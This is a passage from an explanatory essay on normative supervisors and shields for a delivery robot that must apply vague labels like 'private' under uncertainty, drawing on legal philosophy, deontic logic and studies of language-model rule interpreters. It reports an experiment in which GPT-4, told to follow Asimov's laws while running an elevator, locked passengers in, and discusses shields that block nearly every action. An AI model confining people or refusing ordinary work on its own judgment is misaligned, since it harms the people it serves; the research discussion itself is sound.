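Carr and colleagues acknowledge that their shield may be too conservative. Where violations are unfortunate but not critical, they suggest training the agent with the shield and then removing it. The agent committed 1,867 violations during training when they removed the shield suddenly after 1,000 episodes, and 27 when they phased it out. A designer could try the same with a cautious normative supervisor, but the robot would then have no filter when it encountered a kind of door it had not seen in training.

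### When every action is blocked

Support-based shields like this one work badly with a classifier that can output almost any label in any state, because they can then rule out hardly any states. In the taxiing task of Scarbro and Mangal, no list of possible states was winning, so the shield blocked nearly every run at the first step. It treated a state with a probability of 0.49 the same as one with a probability of 0.0001.

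Shields that use probabilities can be set less strictly. In Scarbro and Mangal's results for Refuel, the shield that uses only the latest output avoided all failures at its most cautious setting, but only by stopping nearly every run. With a lower threshold, no runs got stuck, about 97% finished safely and about 3% failed. The stricter setting is therefore better only if a failure is more than about 30 times as bad as a run that gets stuck.

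A stuck agent still has to do something. Scarbro and colleagues mention taking another reading, halting or alerting a human operator, but leave the choice out of scope. Halting may not be possible, as in their taxiing model, where the aircraft moves forward at every step. They also suggest measuring before deployment how often an agent gets stuck, and treating a stuck state as a warning that autonomous control has become risky.

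A delivery robot can usually wait, but waiting in a narrow stairwell may block an escape route. Neufeld's supervisor can always choose an action, but it finds the least bad one by counting rules, without considering how likely or serious each violation would be.

### When refusing is itself a violation

Suppose the robot hears a thud and a groan from a flat. The building's rules require it to go in if someone is hurt and forbid trespassing otherwise. If the robot can't tell whether someone is hurt, either going in or staying out might break a norm, so a shield that blocks any action that might break one will block both.

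The closing rules don't help either. The strict rule keeps the robot out, even though someone may be lying on the floor. The permissive rule allows both actions, so the robot follows its delivery reward and probably drives on. Neufeld's supervisor treats a missing "hurt" label as "not hurt", so the duty to help never arises.

Comparing expected costs still gives an answer. Let q be the probability that someone is hurt and h the cost of leaving an injured person without help. Going in is better if

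q · h > (1 − q) · v

or q > v / (v + h). If leaving an injured person is 100 times as bad as a trespass, the robot should go in as soon as q exceeds about 1%. It would then enter even though it was almost certainly trespassing.

Few tenants would accept this rule. At q = 1%, the robot would intrude on 99 households for every injured person it found, often because it had heard a groan from a television. If 99 intrusions seem worse than leaving one injured person without help, the designer has set h too high or v too low and should reconsider them. Besides entering or leaving, the robot can ring the bell, call through the door or alert the caretaker without trespassing.

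### Looking again

Before the robot looks again or asks someone, the supervisor can calculate how much a correct answer would be worth. Without an answer, it picks the decision with the lower expected loss, which is the smaller of p · v and (1 − p) · w. A perfectly reliable answer removes that loss, so it is worth exactly that amount. With v = 99 and w = 1, such an answer is worth 0.99 at p = 1.2%, almost as much as avoiding a wrong refusal, but only about 0.01 at p = 0.01% or p = 99%.

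A second look can be very useful at the thousand doorways. Suppose the labeling function checks for "private" again from another angle, with errors independent of the first look. Ignoring the invitation reports, it misses both times at an average of only 0.5 of the 200 private places and correctly finds no sign of privacy both times at 722 of the other 800. When both looks find nothing, the probability that entry is forbidden is about 0.06%, so the robot could enter about 722 doorways under the same 1% threshold that kept it out of every doorway after one look. If ivy hides the sign from both angles, the errors are not independent and the second look adds little.

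In *Joint Learning of Reward Machines and Policies*, Verginis, Koprulu and colleagues (2022) describe an agent that keeps checking which labels hold where as it learns. At the start, it knows neither the labels nor the reward machine. It stores a probability for each label in each place, updates it by Bayes' rule after every reading, and treats the label as true if the probability is at least 0.5. If the probabilities change a lot, it discards the reward machine it has learned and starts again.

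The order of the readings does not affect the final probability. If the sensor is equally likely to report a label whether or not the label holds, the probability never changes, however often the agent looks. This may be true of a camera in a dark corridor, and the robot would then need a lamp or a message to the depot instead.

Verginis and colleagues prove that the agent eventually learns the best policy if its labels become correct after a finite number of episodes and the episodes are long enough. For an office with 10 cells and a reward machine with 4 states, the required length is 10,239 steps. In experiments on floor plans of real houses, the agent learned faster with the updates than without them.

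The agent also chose a random action 30% of the time, and no filter stopped it from entering places. In a real building, a robot that explored like this would learn which rooms are private by entering them. However, the sensor model lets the agent read the labels of one place while standing in another, so a robot could make the same updates from the corridor.

Other methods plan where to look. Rodrigues da Silva, Kurtz and Lin (2019), in *Active Perception and Control from Temporal Logic Specifications*, compute plans that include actions to increase the robot's confidence when the task requires it. Taheri and Aksaray (2025), in *Motion Planning Under Temporal Logic Specifications In Semantically Unknown Environments*, start from probabilities for where each label holds and replan while the robot moves. In *Integrated Control and Active Perception in POMDPs for Temporal Logic Tasks* (2025),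 the agent pursues its task while trying to find out whether the labels along its path satisfy a given property, such as "has not trespassed" for the delivery robot.

*Concurrent Semantic Search and Mission Execution for LTL Missions in Unknown Environments* (2026) mentions planners that explore the edge of the known map only where approaching it would not violate the task. The robot needs this restriction at the doorway, because it should read the sign without crossing the threshold. But the restriction also depends on labels, since the corridor leading to the door may itself be private. So the robot needs a default for unlabeled places even while it is trying to find out their labels.

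A supervisor that only filters actions can't make the agent look. The agent needs an action for looking and a reason to choose it. In one of Carr and colleagues' tasks, an agent escaping from a faster robot can scan the whole grid instead of moving. When the shield blocked two of its moves, the agent scanned, which left fewer possible states. In Li and colleagues' kitchen task, by contrast, the robot that updated its beliefs independently never opened the door to check.

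### Asking a person

Asking a question also has a downside, because it takes up someone's time. Suppose asking is half as bad as a wrong refusal and the answer is always correct. With v = 99 and w = 1, the supervisor should allow entry when p is below about 0.5%, refuse it when p is above 50%, and ask in between. After one look at each of the 1,000 doorways, it would have to ask at 789 of them. After two independent looks, it would have to ask only at the roughly 95 doorways where the two looks gave different results.

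Those 95 questions prevent trespasses only if the operator checks each one before answering. Entry is allowed at about 78 of these doorways, so an operator who checks properly will mostly answer "yes" and may stop checking. If the operator approved every request, the robot would trespass about 17 times, more than the 12 times it did with the original supervisor, which never asked.

It also matters whom the robot asks. An operator at the depot may interpret the same camera image better than the classifier does, but cannot see a sign that the image doesn't show. The tenant knows things that the image doesn't show and can also change the facts, because answering "come in" is an invitation. The tenant is therefore the best person to ask, provided that the person at the door is the tenant and not a visiting child. Ringing the bell at midnight may break another rule, so the norms also have to cover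 asking questions.

If nobody answers, the supervisor returns to its default. For an ordinary delivery, silence doesn't give the robot permission to enter, so it should leave. After a thud and a groan, silence makes it more likely that someone is hurt, so the robot has more reason to go in or call for help.

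## What if the category itself is vague?

Asking the tenant works only if the tenant has an answer. Suppose the robot can go through either of two gates. Ivy covers the sign on the first, which reads either "Private" or "Public footpath", and the robot could find out which by checking the land register. The second gate has no sign and leads into a courtyard shared by several blocks of flats. Residents dry their washing there, the gate stands open all day, and people from the next street cut through to the bus stop. The robot and the neighbours know all this, but the neighbours still disagree about whether the courtyard is private.

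A classifier may give "private" a probability of 0.5 at both gates. More data, such as a photograph from the other side, would help at the gate with the ivy. More photographs of the courtyard would show more washing, but they wouldn't settle whether the courtyard counts as private.

### No vehicles in the park

Legal philosophers call this feature of words open texture. The standard example is from a 1958 article by the British philosopher H. L. A. Hart, quoted on Harvard's *legal theory* pages. He imagined a rule that forbids taking a vehicle into a public park. The rule plainly covers cars, but it is unclear whether it covers bicycles, roller skates or toy cars. Hart concluded that a general word has a "core of settled meaning" surrounded by a "penumbra of debatable cases".

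The term "open texture" goes back to the philosopher Friedrich Waismann, who applied it to language in general. Thornton, in *Closing In on Open Texture*, distinguishes it from ordinary vagueness. People already know the borderline cases of a word like "tall", but open texture also concerns cases that nobody has thought of yet. For example, a town that banned vehicles from its park in 1958 had no reason to consider whether a delivery robot is a vehicle.

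The American legal scholar Lon Fuller objected that even core cases can be open to doubt. Schauer (2008) recounts in *A Critical Guide to Vehicles in the Park* that Fuller thought the language of a rule can never settle a legal outcome by itself. Fuller's example was a working military truck that local people want to put on a pedestal in the park as a war memorial. The truck is certainly a vehicle, so any doubt about the case comes from the purpose of the rule. A flat that builders have gutted raises the same problem for the robot, because it is private but has no tenant to disturb. Even if the labeling function correctly labels the flat "private", people can still disagree about whether the norm bars the robot from entering, and a better label would not settle that disagreement.

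Some of Hart's followers think that law must always leave room for such exceptions. Schauer (2011), in *On the Open Texture of Law*, rejects the claim that law necessarily has an open texture beyond that of its language. If he is right, a designer could build a supervisor that applies "private" literally, even to the gutted flat. The courtyard would remain a problem, because the meaning of "private" doesn't settle whether the word applies there.

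### Fixing a definition in advance

The building's manager could define any place on the building's plot as private. The courtyard would then be private, so the robot would always stay out, and anyone could look up the reason.

But the definition also applies to cases its author did not have in mind. The front steps lie on the plot too, so the robot could no longer reach the bell. *Rules, Cases, and Reasoning* (2024) mentions that bees are sometimes legally fish. California's wildlife code defines "fish" to include invertebrates, and a court accepted that officials could protect bumblebees under that definition.

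Two careful drafters can also define the same category differently without noticing. In *By Their Fruits You Will Know Them* (2026), language models translated ten provisions of EU law into formal rules, producing nine versions of each. A solver then searched for cases that two versions of the same provision decide differently. Versions with similar structures did not reliably decide cases more alike, and some of the differences matched controversies among legal commentators.

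The same search would be useful to the manager. Suppose a colleague prefers to call a place private if it is behind a locked door or gate:

| Place | "On the plot" | "Behind a lock" |
|---|---|---|
| flat | private | private |
| shared courtyard, gate open | private | not private |
| front steps | private | not private |
| locked community garden across the street | not private | private |
| public library | not private | not private |

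The two of them now have three cases to discuss. The search can find only cases that differ in facts the definitions mention, so it would never find the gutted flat.

He, Nadeem and colleagues (2025) automated part of the drafting in *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence*. They prompted a language model to read a rule in 12 ways that resemble judges' methods, such as reading words narrowly or broadly. A program then reworded the rule until the 12 readings gave more similar verdicts. This made verdicts more consistent on real chatbot conversations. But the readings can also agree on a bad rule if it is clear, so somebody still has to check that the new wording forbids what the old one was meant to forbid.

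Some terms may have no single correct formalization. *Closing the Loop* (2026) considers this possibility and suggests a smaller job for formal methods, checking that an argument about such a term addresses every required factor.

### Permitting only what every reading permits

The manager may not want to choose a definition at all. Philosophers have a method for reasoning with a vague word that nobody has made precise, called supervaluation. It considers every acceptable way of making the word precise, and counts a sentence as true only if it is true under all of them. For permissions this becomes:

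a is permitted in s if, for every reading r in R, the norms permit a given L_r(s)

R is the set of reasonable readings, and L_r(s) is the set of labels that hold in state s under reading r. The robot takes an action only if every reading in R allows it. If R contains "on the plot" and "behind a lock", the robot stays out of the courtyard and the community garden and goes into the library. The conformal shield applies the same test to a set of possible states of the world.

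Each reading has to stay the same across all the norms. Suppose again that the building forbids leaving a parcel unattended unless the place is private. The courtyard then looks like this:

| Reading | Enter | Leave the parcel there | Enter and leave the parcel |
|---|---|---|---|
| private | forbidden | allowed | forbidden |
| not private | allowed | forbidden | forbidden |

A more lenient supervisor might permit any act that at least one reasonable reading permits. If it judged the acts one at a time, it would let the robot in and then let it leave the parcel, although no single reading permits both. The same thing can happen if a language model interprets "private" separately for each norm.

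It is difficult to decide which readings count as reasonable. He and colleagues require that a reading rely on the text, have some legal or practical support and be free of contradictions. In one test, they treated five open-weight language models as a panel of reasonable readers and gave them 56 rules adapted from the principles that the AI company Anthropic wrote for its Claude models. For 20 of the rules, at least one model disagreed with the others in more than half of the conversations. For a rule about desiring only humanity's benefit, this happened in more than 85% of them.

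A supervisor that needed all five votes would withhold permission in all of those conversations. "Private" is much clearer than "humanity's benefit", so the robot would be refused permission less often. But adding a reading to R can only remove permissions, and an eccentric reading can remove many. In the courtyard case, the method forbids the robot to cross, as a strict default would. People who walk through the courtyard to the bus stop every day would find that odd.

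### Comparing with decided cases

Courts in common-law countries settle vague words one dispute at a time, and later courts follow the earlier decisions. In 2018, for example, the US Supreme Court held that the exception allowing police to search vehicles without a warrant does not apply to a vehicle parked a few feet from a house, because the land immediately around a home shares the home's protection. *Rules, Cases, and Reasoning* explains that, over time, such precedents narrow how people may read a phrase. A decision can do this by giving criteria for a word or by listing things that the word covers or excludes. *Case Frames and Case-Based Arguments in Statutory Interpretation* (2024) points out that neither kind of list has to be complete.

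Researchers in AI and law turn this practice into a procedure by describing each case with factors, which are facts that count for or against a label. Suppose the manager has already decided about two yards:

| Place | Factors for "private" | Factors against | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yard A | enclosed, washing | gate open | private |
| Yard B | enclosed | used as a through route, shop inside | not private |
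| Shared courtyard | enclosed, washing | gate open, used as a through route | ? |

A past decision for "private" binds a new case if the new case has all the factors that supported the decision and no opposing factor that was absent from the original case. The decision on yard A therefore settles any enclosed yard with washing and an open gate, with or without a notice for residents. It doesn't settle the shared courtyard, because people walk through the courtyard but not through yard A. The decision on yard B doesn't settle it either, because the courtyard has washing and yard B doesn't.

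So the manager has to decide, but only once. Suppose four possible factors count for "private" and three count against, which makes 128 combinations. The decision about yard A settles 8 of them. If she calls the shared courtyard private, that decision settles 16, including those 8. If she adds that the washing alone is reason enough, the decision settles 32.

This method handles unforeseen kinds of places better than a fixed definition does, because it can return "undecided" where a definition would return an arbitrary answer. It also breaks "private" into facts that are easier to detect, though some of these are vague too. For example, somebody has to decide how many people must cut through a yard before it counts as a through route. Until the manager answers, the robot needs one of the defaults for missing labels.

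### Interpreting on the spot

The remaining option is to let a person or a language model interpret the word whenever the question comes up. In *How Should AI Interpret Rules?* (2021), the computer scientist John Licato argues that an agent can't reliably follow laws, contracts or even most instructions unless it can reason about open-textured terms, because real rules are full of them. He thought the AI of the time couldn't do this reasoning. He proposes that an agent construct arguments for the competing interpretations and act on the one whose arguments are hardest to defeat. In the courtyard example, an argument based on the washing would have to withstand the objection that half the neighbourhood walks past it.

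O'Keefe (2025), who works on law and AI, considers much of the older pessimism outdated because language models can now read laws in plain English without anyone coding them as rules. According to *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs* (2026), one US judge has already asked ChatGPT what "landscaping" means, and another asked whether it is harmful to leave a dog in a car for over an hour on a 98-degree day. Deciding whether to apply a "harm" label involves the same kind of question.

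He and colleagues give an example of how such an interpretation can go wrong. They gave GPT-4 Isaac Asimov's laws of robotics, which forbid a robot to let a human come to harm, and told it that it was operating an elevator. An earlier passenger had mentioned a lockdown over a deadly virus, and a couple who seemed not to know about it wanted to go to the lobby. GPT-4 locked them in. When the researchers said that some time had passed, it let them out because keeping them there might do more harm.

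#### Does the wording of the question matter?

In *Prompting from the bench*, Purushothama, Min and colleagues (2025) tested this on 138 invented insurance disputes, such as whether a GPS device counts as a car accessory. An earlier study had collected about 30 human answers to each dispute. The researchers gave every dispute to 15 language models in nine wordings, for example with "no or yes" instead of "yes or no", or asking whether the person is *not* covered.

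Only 9 of the 2,070 combinations of model and dispute produced the same judgement under all nine wordings. When the researchers changed "do you agree that he is covered" to "do you agree that he is not covered", the share of disputes that a large Llama model judged to be covered shifted by more than 40 percentage points. Three models each gave the same answer to all 138 disputes under the basic wording.

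GPT-4 matched people best. With its cut-off tuned to the human answers, it agreed with the majority in 83% of the disputes, compared with 61% for a program that always answers "covered". In one dispute it strongly favoured "covered" although only 17% of people did.

These results probably understate how well current language models do. The models were old, they had to answer without reasoning first, and some of the wordings, such as those that involve disagreeing with a negative statement, confuse people too. But even without the four most troublesome wordings, the answers were unanimous in only a third of cases. *Speaking of Language* (2026) reports that leading models depend less on phrasing than smaller ones and agree somewhat with people, but still give implausible answers when they have to choose between yes and no. It recommends using them at most to generate arguments on both sides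 for a human judge to examine.

#### Does it matter which other rules are in view?

Newer models have a different weakness. In *Aligning Judge Models to Be Logically Consistent Multi-Rule Interpreters*, Liao, Nadeem and colleagues (2026) took 57 rules from OpenAI's document on how its models should behave. Six models, including GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Haiku 5.5, judged 500 chatbot conversations, once with each rule alone and once with all 57 together.

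Depending on the model, between 65% and 79% of the rules got significantly different verdicts when judged alone than when judged with the full list, and the models were almost always more lenient with the full list. In one conversation, a parent asked whether melatonin was safe for a ten-year-old, and the chatbot replied that it generally was and suggested trying it for a few weeks. Claude Haiku 5.5 found a violation when given only the rule against giving regulated advice, but none when given all the rules.

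Liao and colleagues then compared a model's verdict on a whole list of rules with its verdicts on each rule separately. The joint and separate verdicts conflicted in roughly 10 to 30% of conversations with two rules, and in 40 to 80% with 57 rules. Making the model go through the rules one at a time within a single answer helped three of the models and made two worse. Training a model to be consistent worked better, but a designer can train the joint verdict to match the separate ones or the other way round, and consistency doesn't show which is right. The joint verdict may be right, since lawyers often read a rule in light of the rules around it.

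In Neufeld's design, the supervisor can ask the model about a single label, such as "private", in a separate call with fixed wording. The theorem prover then combines the labels with the norms. This is an advantage because the model's answer cannot become more lenient when the manager adds ten unrelated rules.

#### Would a person do better?

A person at the depot can be inconsistent too. In *An Experimental Guide to Vehicles in the Park*, Struchiner, Hannikainen and Almeida (2020) found that people gave more weight to a rule's moral purpose when they judged spontaneously, and kept closer to its text when conditions encouraged analysis. A busy operator might therefore let the robot through the courtyard because it disturbs nobody, then refuse after rereading the rule.

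People's disagreement with each other also limits how well any model can do, because a model can't match the human answer about the courtyard if there isn't one. *How Do LLMs Understand Legal Philosophy?* (2026) compared how people and models judged material on 14 questions of legal philosophy. On the five questions where people agreed with each other most (76 to 81% of comparisons), the models also agreed with people most (75 to 79%). On the question where people agreed least, both figures were around 50%.

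### What a split vote does to a classifier

As in the earlier example of the shared stairwell, a classifier that learns only the majority's answer hides any disagreement among the annotators, the people who supplied the labels. A few annotators can also decide the majority. If 16 of 30 residents call the courtyard private, training pushes the classifier's probability that it is private towards 1, but if two of those 16 had changed their minds, training would have pushed it towards 0. *Distributions In, Distributions Out* (2025) describes this effect as false confidence on inherently ambiguous cases.

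Majority labels do change in practice. *An Assessment of Human vs. Model Uncertainty in Soft-Label Learning and Calibration* (2026) reports a study in which people relabeled a set of deliberately ambiguous images. They disagreed on about 80% of the images, and on about a third the new majority label differed from the original.

The simplest remedy is to train on the shares. If a share q of annotators chose "private", the loss for a classifier that gives it probability p becomes

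−q ln p − (1 − q) ln(1 − p)

This is smallest when p = q, so for the courtyard the classifier learns to output about 0.53. *Instance-Level Costs for Nuanced Classifier Evaluation* (2026) reports a large comparison in which this method beat more complicated ones, as did the equally simple method of treating each person's answer as a separate example.

The classifier now outputs about 0.5 for both the courtyard and the gate with the ivy, but the robot should look again only at the gate. At the courtyard, the robot should follow whatever rule the manager has chosen for disputed places.

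### Keeping the two doubts apart

Some methods compute two scores from the image, one for how ambiguous it is and one for how unfamiliar it is, often by training several versions of the classifier. If their outputs differ widely, the image is probably unlike anything in the training data. If they all output about 0.5, this suggests that images of this kind can go either way. *Interpretable Uncertainty Routing Separating Emotion Ambiguity from Distribution Shift* (2026) uses two such scores for photographs of faces. It passes ambiguous expressions on for a decision and rejects unfamiliar images. A single score with one threshold would have grouped the two together.

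The separation was imperfect. The ambiguity score had a rank correlation of 0.66 with the annotators' disagreement, but the unfamiliarity score also reached 0.59. More importantly, neither score would distinguish the ivy case from the courtyard case. If the training data contain many signs behind ivy, half of them private, every version of the classifier will output 0.5 for the ivy case too. The two scores can detect a kind of gate that the robot has never seen, but for a familiar kind, they cannot show whether an output of 0.5 comes from a hidden fact or from disagreement over a word's meaning.

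For that, the designer has to predict the facts and the use of the word separately. A classifier estimates P(f), the probability of each possible set of facts f, such as what the sign reads and whether the gate is open. Annotators who have a full description of f supply q_f, the share who would call such a place private. The overall probability p is the average of q_f, weighted by P(f), and its variance splits exactly in two:

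p(1 − p) = Σ P(f) · q_f(1 − q_f) + Σ P(f) · (q_f − p)²

The first sum measures disagreement over the word, and the second measures uncertainty about the facts. The table below rounds the courtyard's share to 0.5. Its last row adds a case at dusk, when the robot assigns a 70% probability to being in the shared courtyard and 30% to being in a shop's yard that nobody calls private.

| Place | p | Dispute over the word | Doubt about the facts |
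|---|---|---|---|
| gate with ivy | 0.50 | 0 | 0.25 |
| shared courtyard | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0 |
| courtyard at dusk | 0.35 | 0.175 | 0.053 |

At dusk, a perfect second look would remove only about 23% of the total on average, so a rule for disputed places matters more.

Dong, Thorburn and colleagues (2026), in *A Contextual Measure of Ambiguity in Prescriptive Text*, use the same identity to split the dispute itself. They ask each person whether a rule permits a case and whether it prohibits it, and average the two answers into a number x between 0 and 1. Someone who answers "no" to both gets 0.5. This can easily happen when a rule bans using AI for homework and the case is a student who quizzes herself with it. If x̄ is the average over ℓ people and s² the variance between them, the disagreement is

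4x̄(1 − x̄) = (4/ℓ) Σ x(1 − x) + 4s²

If every resident is undecided about whether the courtyard is private, the total is 1 and all of it comes from the first term. If half are sure that it is and half are sure that it isn't, the total is still 1, but all of it comes from the second term. Undecided residents may be waiting for a clearer rule, while residents who are sure but disagree need someone with the authority to decide between them.

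Chen (2023), in *Judgment Sieve*, tested whether it helps to treat individual uncertainty and disagreement between people differently. People rated the similarity of word pairs and the toxicity of online comments. After a first round, they got more context on items where individuals were unsure, and discussed items on which they disagreed. Among the most uncertain tenth of the items, individual uncertainty fell by 21% and 26% in the two tasks, and disagreement by 22% and 11%. In a simulation, giving every item the same treatment reduced one kind of uncertainty and increased the other. Most of the disagreement remained even after discussion. *Who Determines the Meaning of an Emotion?* (2026) describes the same limit for emotion labels, where part of the variation is resolved as more people answer and part persists.

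All this takes more annotators than a majority vote does. If 2 of 4 residents call a place private, the true share among all residents could lie almost anywhere between 7% and 93%. *Subjective Logic Encodings* (2025) therefore records how certain each share is, along with the annotators' confidence and reliability. Estimating a share near one half to within 10 percentage points takes about 96 people per case. Dong and colleagues paid each participant 6 dollars for 40 judgements. At that rate, 96 people for each of 1,000 photographs would cost about 14,400 dollars, and the designer would also have to write down the full facts of every place.

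Simulated annotators are cheaper than human ones but can't yet replace them. Dong and colleagues had language models play 30 people with different views and apply 20 university policies on free speech to 20 real controversies. The models' ranking of the policies by ambiguity had a correlation of 0.48 with the ranking from human participants. Asking a model directly how ambiguous a policy is worked much worse. The researchers also wrote policies to sound decisive but divide people, or the reverse. The models' direct ratings of these policies were in nearly the opposite order to the disagreement among simulated readers. So a supervisor should not rely on a language model to notice by itself that "private" is in dispute at the courtyard.

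## Does permission depend on the facts or on what the agent can see?

The sign on a doctor's private consulting room has fallen behind a radiator. A delivery robot sees no sign on the door, drives in and interrupts a patient's examination. Everyone agrees that the room is private, and the robot's camera was working properly, but people can still disagree about whether the robot was permitted to enter.

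On the fact-based view, the robot was not permitted to enter because the room was private, and the missing sign is at most an excuse. On the evidence-based view, it was permitted to enter because everything it could detect pointed to a public room. Calling the supervisor's verdict a "false permission" assumes the fact-based view, since it means comparing the verdict with the true facts. But a supervisor has only its labels to work from, so if a designer writes "do not enter a private place", the machine enforces "do not enter a place labeled private".

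### Ten miners and two shafts

Kolodny and MacFarlane (2010), in *Ifs and Oughts*, compare the two views using an example that goes back to the philosopher Donald Regan. Ten miners are all in shaft A or all in shaft B, and the rescuers don't know which. Water is rising, and there are enough sandbags to block only one shaft, which would send all the water into the other:

| Action | Miners in A | Miners in B |
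|---|---|---|
| Block A | all saved | all drown |
| Block B | all drown | all saved |
| Block neither | one drowns | one drowns |

Almost everyone agrees that the rescuers ought to block neither shaft. This is a problem for the fact-based view, which holds that people ought to do whatever is best given all the facts, known and unknown. On that view, the rescuers ought to block the shaft the miners are in, but they don't know which shaft that is.

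The philosopher G. E. Moore's reply to this kind of objection was that people could justifiably claim they ought to do something if it was very probably the best choice. But the rescuers know that blocking neither shaft is not the best choice. Kolodny and MacFarlane add the example of a driver at a blind country crossroads. Speeding through is very probably best, since there is probably no car coming, but the driver still ought to slow down. If the only danger were a mud puddle, speeding through might be fine, even with the same probabilities and the same ranking of outcomes. So what the driver ought to do also depends on how bad each outcome is.

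A robot can face the miners' problem too. Suppose it hears someone fall behind one of two doors and can't tell which. Given all the facts, the best choice is to go straight through the right door, since that would be quicker than fetching the caretaker. But fetching the caretaker may well be what the robot ought to do.

The best argument for the fact-based view comes from advice. Suppose someone who knows that the miners are in shaft A hears a rescuer say that she ought to leave both shafts open. He answers, "No, you ought to block shaft A." If what she ought to do depends only on what she knows, she was right and he is wrong, which is hard to believe.

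A defender of the evidence-based view could say that his answer becomes true because it gives her new evidence. Kolodny and MacFarlane reply that this doesn't explain why he says "No", which contradicts what she has just said. The defence also fails if she has reason to distrust him. Suppose the caretaker messages the robot that the consulting room is private, but the robot's software rejects the message because it can't verify the sender. On the evidence-based view, the robot may still go in, and the caretaker is wrong to think otherwise. The patient, too, would find it odd to hear that the robot had permission.

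### One "ought" or several?

Many philosophers conclude that "ought" has an objective sense and a subjective one. Kolodny and MacFarlane object that the rescuer and her adviser would then be talking past each other, although they clearly disagree. They also argue that two senses are not enough. Suppose another adviser doesn't know where the miners are but knows how the water will flow, and sees that blocking shaft A is now the only way to be sure of saving nine. Blocking A is not the best choice given all the facts or given what the rescuer knows, so his "ought" would need a third sense.

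In their own account, "ought" has a single meaning, but whether an "ought" sentence is true depends on an information state, the set of ways the world might be given what someone knows. A function picks out the best of these possibilities. Learning more can change which ones are best, so leaving both shafts open is best while the miners' location is unknown, but not once someone finds out where they are.

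This account requires rejecting an argument that looks valid. If the miners are in A, the rescuers ought to block A. If they are in B, the rescuers ought to block B. The miners are in one or the other, so it seems to follow that the rescuers ought to block one of the shafts. Kolodny and MacFarlane trace the mistake to modus ponens, the step from "if p, then q" and "p" to "q". They consider the step safe when p is known, but not when someone merely supposes p for the sake of argument. Some critics keep modus ponens and hold that someone who learns a new fact may have to withdraw a conclusion about what one ought to do. Dowell (2025), in *Deontic Modal Expressions*, surveys the debate.

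A supervisor uses factual detachment to infer a ban on entering from "private". This is a case of modus ponens, so the miners example applies to supervisors too. If a labeling function gives "in A" a probability of 51% and the supervisor treats "in A" as a fact, the supervisor will require the rescuers to block shaft A. On average, 4.9 miners would then die, compared with one if both shafts stay open. Blocking A leads to fewer deaths on average only if the probability of "in A" is above 90%.

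The miners example also shows a limit of trying every value of an unknown label and comparing the verdicts. If the norm is to do what is best given the facts, leaving both shafts open is forbidden wherever the miners are, so the method would rule out the right action. It worked for the parcel norms because each of them forbade leaving the parcel regardless of the robot's other options. The method fails when an act is forbidden only because a better one exists, and which act is better depends on the unknown value. If the labeling function can return "unknown", a designer could instead add the rule "if the location is unknown, leave both shafts open".

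### Duties that require knowledge

In *The Logic of Knowledge Based Obligation*, Pacuit, Parikh and Cogan (2006) define an agent's duties partly by what the agent knows. In their example, Uma, a doctor, has no duty to treat her neighbour Sam until she learns from his daughter that he is ill.

Their logic distinguishes the global history, which contains every event so far, from an agent's local history, which contains only the events that the agent observed. The agent cannot tell two global histories apart if they give it the same local history, and it knows only what is true in all the histories it cannot tell apart. Each complete history also has a value. Two definitions follow:

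- An action a is good, written G(a), if all the best continuations of the present history include a.
- Agent i has a duty to do a if i knows that a is good, written K_i G(a).

In this logic, the ban on entering becomes a duty to wait outside. In all the best continuations, the robot waits if the room is private and delivers the parcel if it is public. Without the sign, the robot can't tell the private-room histories from the public-room ones, so it doesn't know that waiting is good and has no duty to wait.

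Pacuit and colleagues' definition of permission, unlike their definition of duty, doesn't mention knowledge. An agent may do something if at least one of the best continuations includes it. At the consulting room, no best continuation includes entering, so the robot is not permitted to enter, although it has no duty to stay out. Deontic logic normally treats permission as the absence of a duty to refrain, so a designer who used these definitions would have to decide whether permission should depend on knowledge too.

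Knowledge is also a demanding condition, since even a "private" sign could be a prank. Pacuit and colleagues therefore add default obligations, which require only a justified belief, one that holds in all the histories the agent considers most plausible. If someone hangs a "private" sign on the library, the robot has a default obligation to stay out until it learns better. It has no such obligation at the unmarked consulting room, assuming that rooms without signs are usually public. *How Knowledge Triggers Obligation* (2021) extends an earlier logic of this kind to cover how learning something creates a duty.

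Someone else may have a duty to supply the missing knowledge. In another example, Uma is about to give a patient a drug without knowing he is allergic to it, and a nurse who knows has to tell her. Similarly, a caretaker who sees the sign on the floor should put it back or warn the robots. But this duty can disappear if many people see the sign. Pacuit and colleagues compare two men who see a boy drowning, one alone on the beach and the other among fifty people. The man on the crowded beach may reasonably think someone else is better placed to help, so he has no default obligation. The building's rules should therefore name the person who has to report missing signs.

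### Comparing actions without knowing the facts

The American philosopher John Horty works in a tradition called stit logic, short for "seeing to it that". In his original theory, an agent ought to bring about whatever results from all of its best available actions, and the facts alone determine which actions are best. Ramírez Abarca and Broersen (2019), in *A Logic of Objective and Subjective Oughts*, describe three puzzles that Horty raised about adding knowledge to this theory. In each of them, someone hides a coin, and the agent can bet on heads, bet on tails or not bet. The puzzles differ only in the payoffs, in euros:

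| Puzzle | Right bet | Wrong bet | No bet | Result of simply adding knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 0 | 5 | The agent knows that it ought to bet. |
| 2 | 10 | 0 | 10 | The agent doesn't know that it ought not to bet. |
| 3 | 10 | 0 | 0 | The agent knows that it ought to win, but it can't knowingly do so. |

The first result follows because betting correctly is best whichever side is up, just as blocking the correct shaft is always best in the miners' case. The second result is odd because not betting pays as much as a correct bet and carries no risk. In the third puzzle, the agent knows its obligation but can't use it to choose an action.

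Horty's epistemic oughts (2019) compare action types, which *Action Types in Stit Semantics* (Horty and Pacuit 2017) added to the logic. "Bet on heads" is the same type whichever side is up, although the payoff differs. One type beats another if it is at least as good in every situation that the agent can't rule out, and better in at least one. The agent ought to do whatever all the unbeaten types have in common. In puzzle 2, not betting beats both bets, so the agent ought not to bet. In puzzle 3, both bets beat not betting, so the agent ought to bet, but it has no obligation to win. In puzzle 1, no type beats any other, so the agent may choose any of them.

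Whether the robot may enter the consulting room depends on what counts as good. If only violations count, waiting is as good as entering when the room is public and better when it is private, so waiting beats entering and the robot ought to stay out. Pacuit and colleagues' logic gives the opposite verdict, although it too makes duties depend on what the agent knows. But if a successful delivery has any value, entering is slightly better when the room is public, so neither option beats the other and the robot may go in. The comparison ignores how likely and how large these differences are, which is also why it does not oblige the rescuers to leave both shafts open.

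*A Deontic Stit Logic Based on Beliefs and Expected Utility* (Ramírez Abarca and Broersen, 2021) represents beliefs as probabilities and bases a further kind of "ought" on expected utility. If both shafts are equally likely, blocking one saves five miners on average and blocking neither saves nine, so the rescuers ought to block neither.

The doorway norm then reads differently in each theory:

| Theory | Norm at the doorway | Robot at the bare door |
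|---|---|---|
| Facts only | Stay out if the place is private and nobody has invited you. | must stay out |
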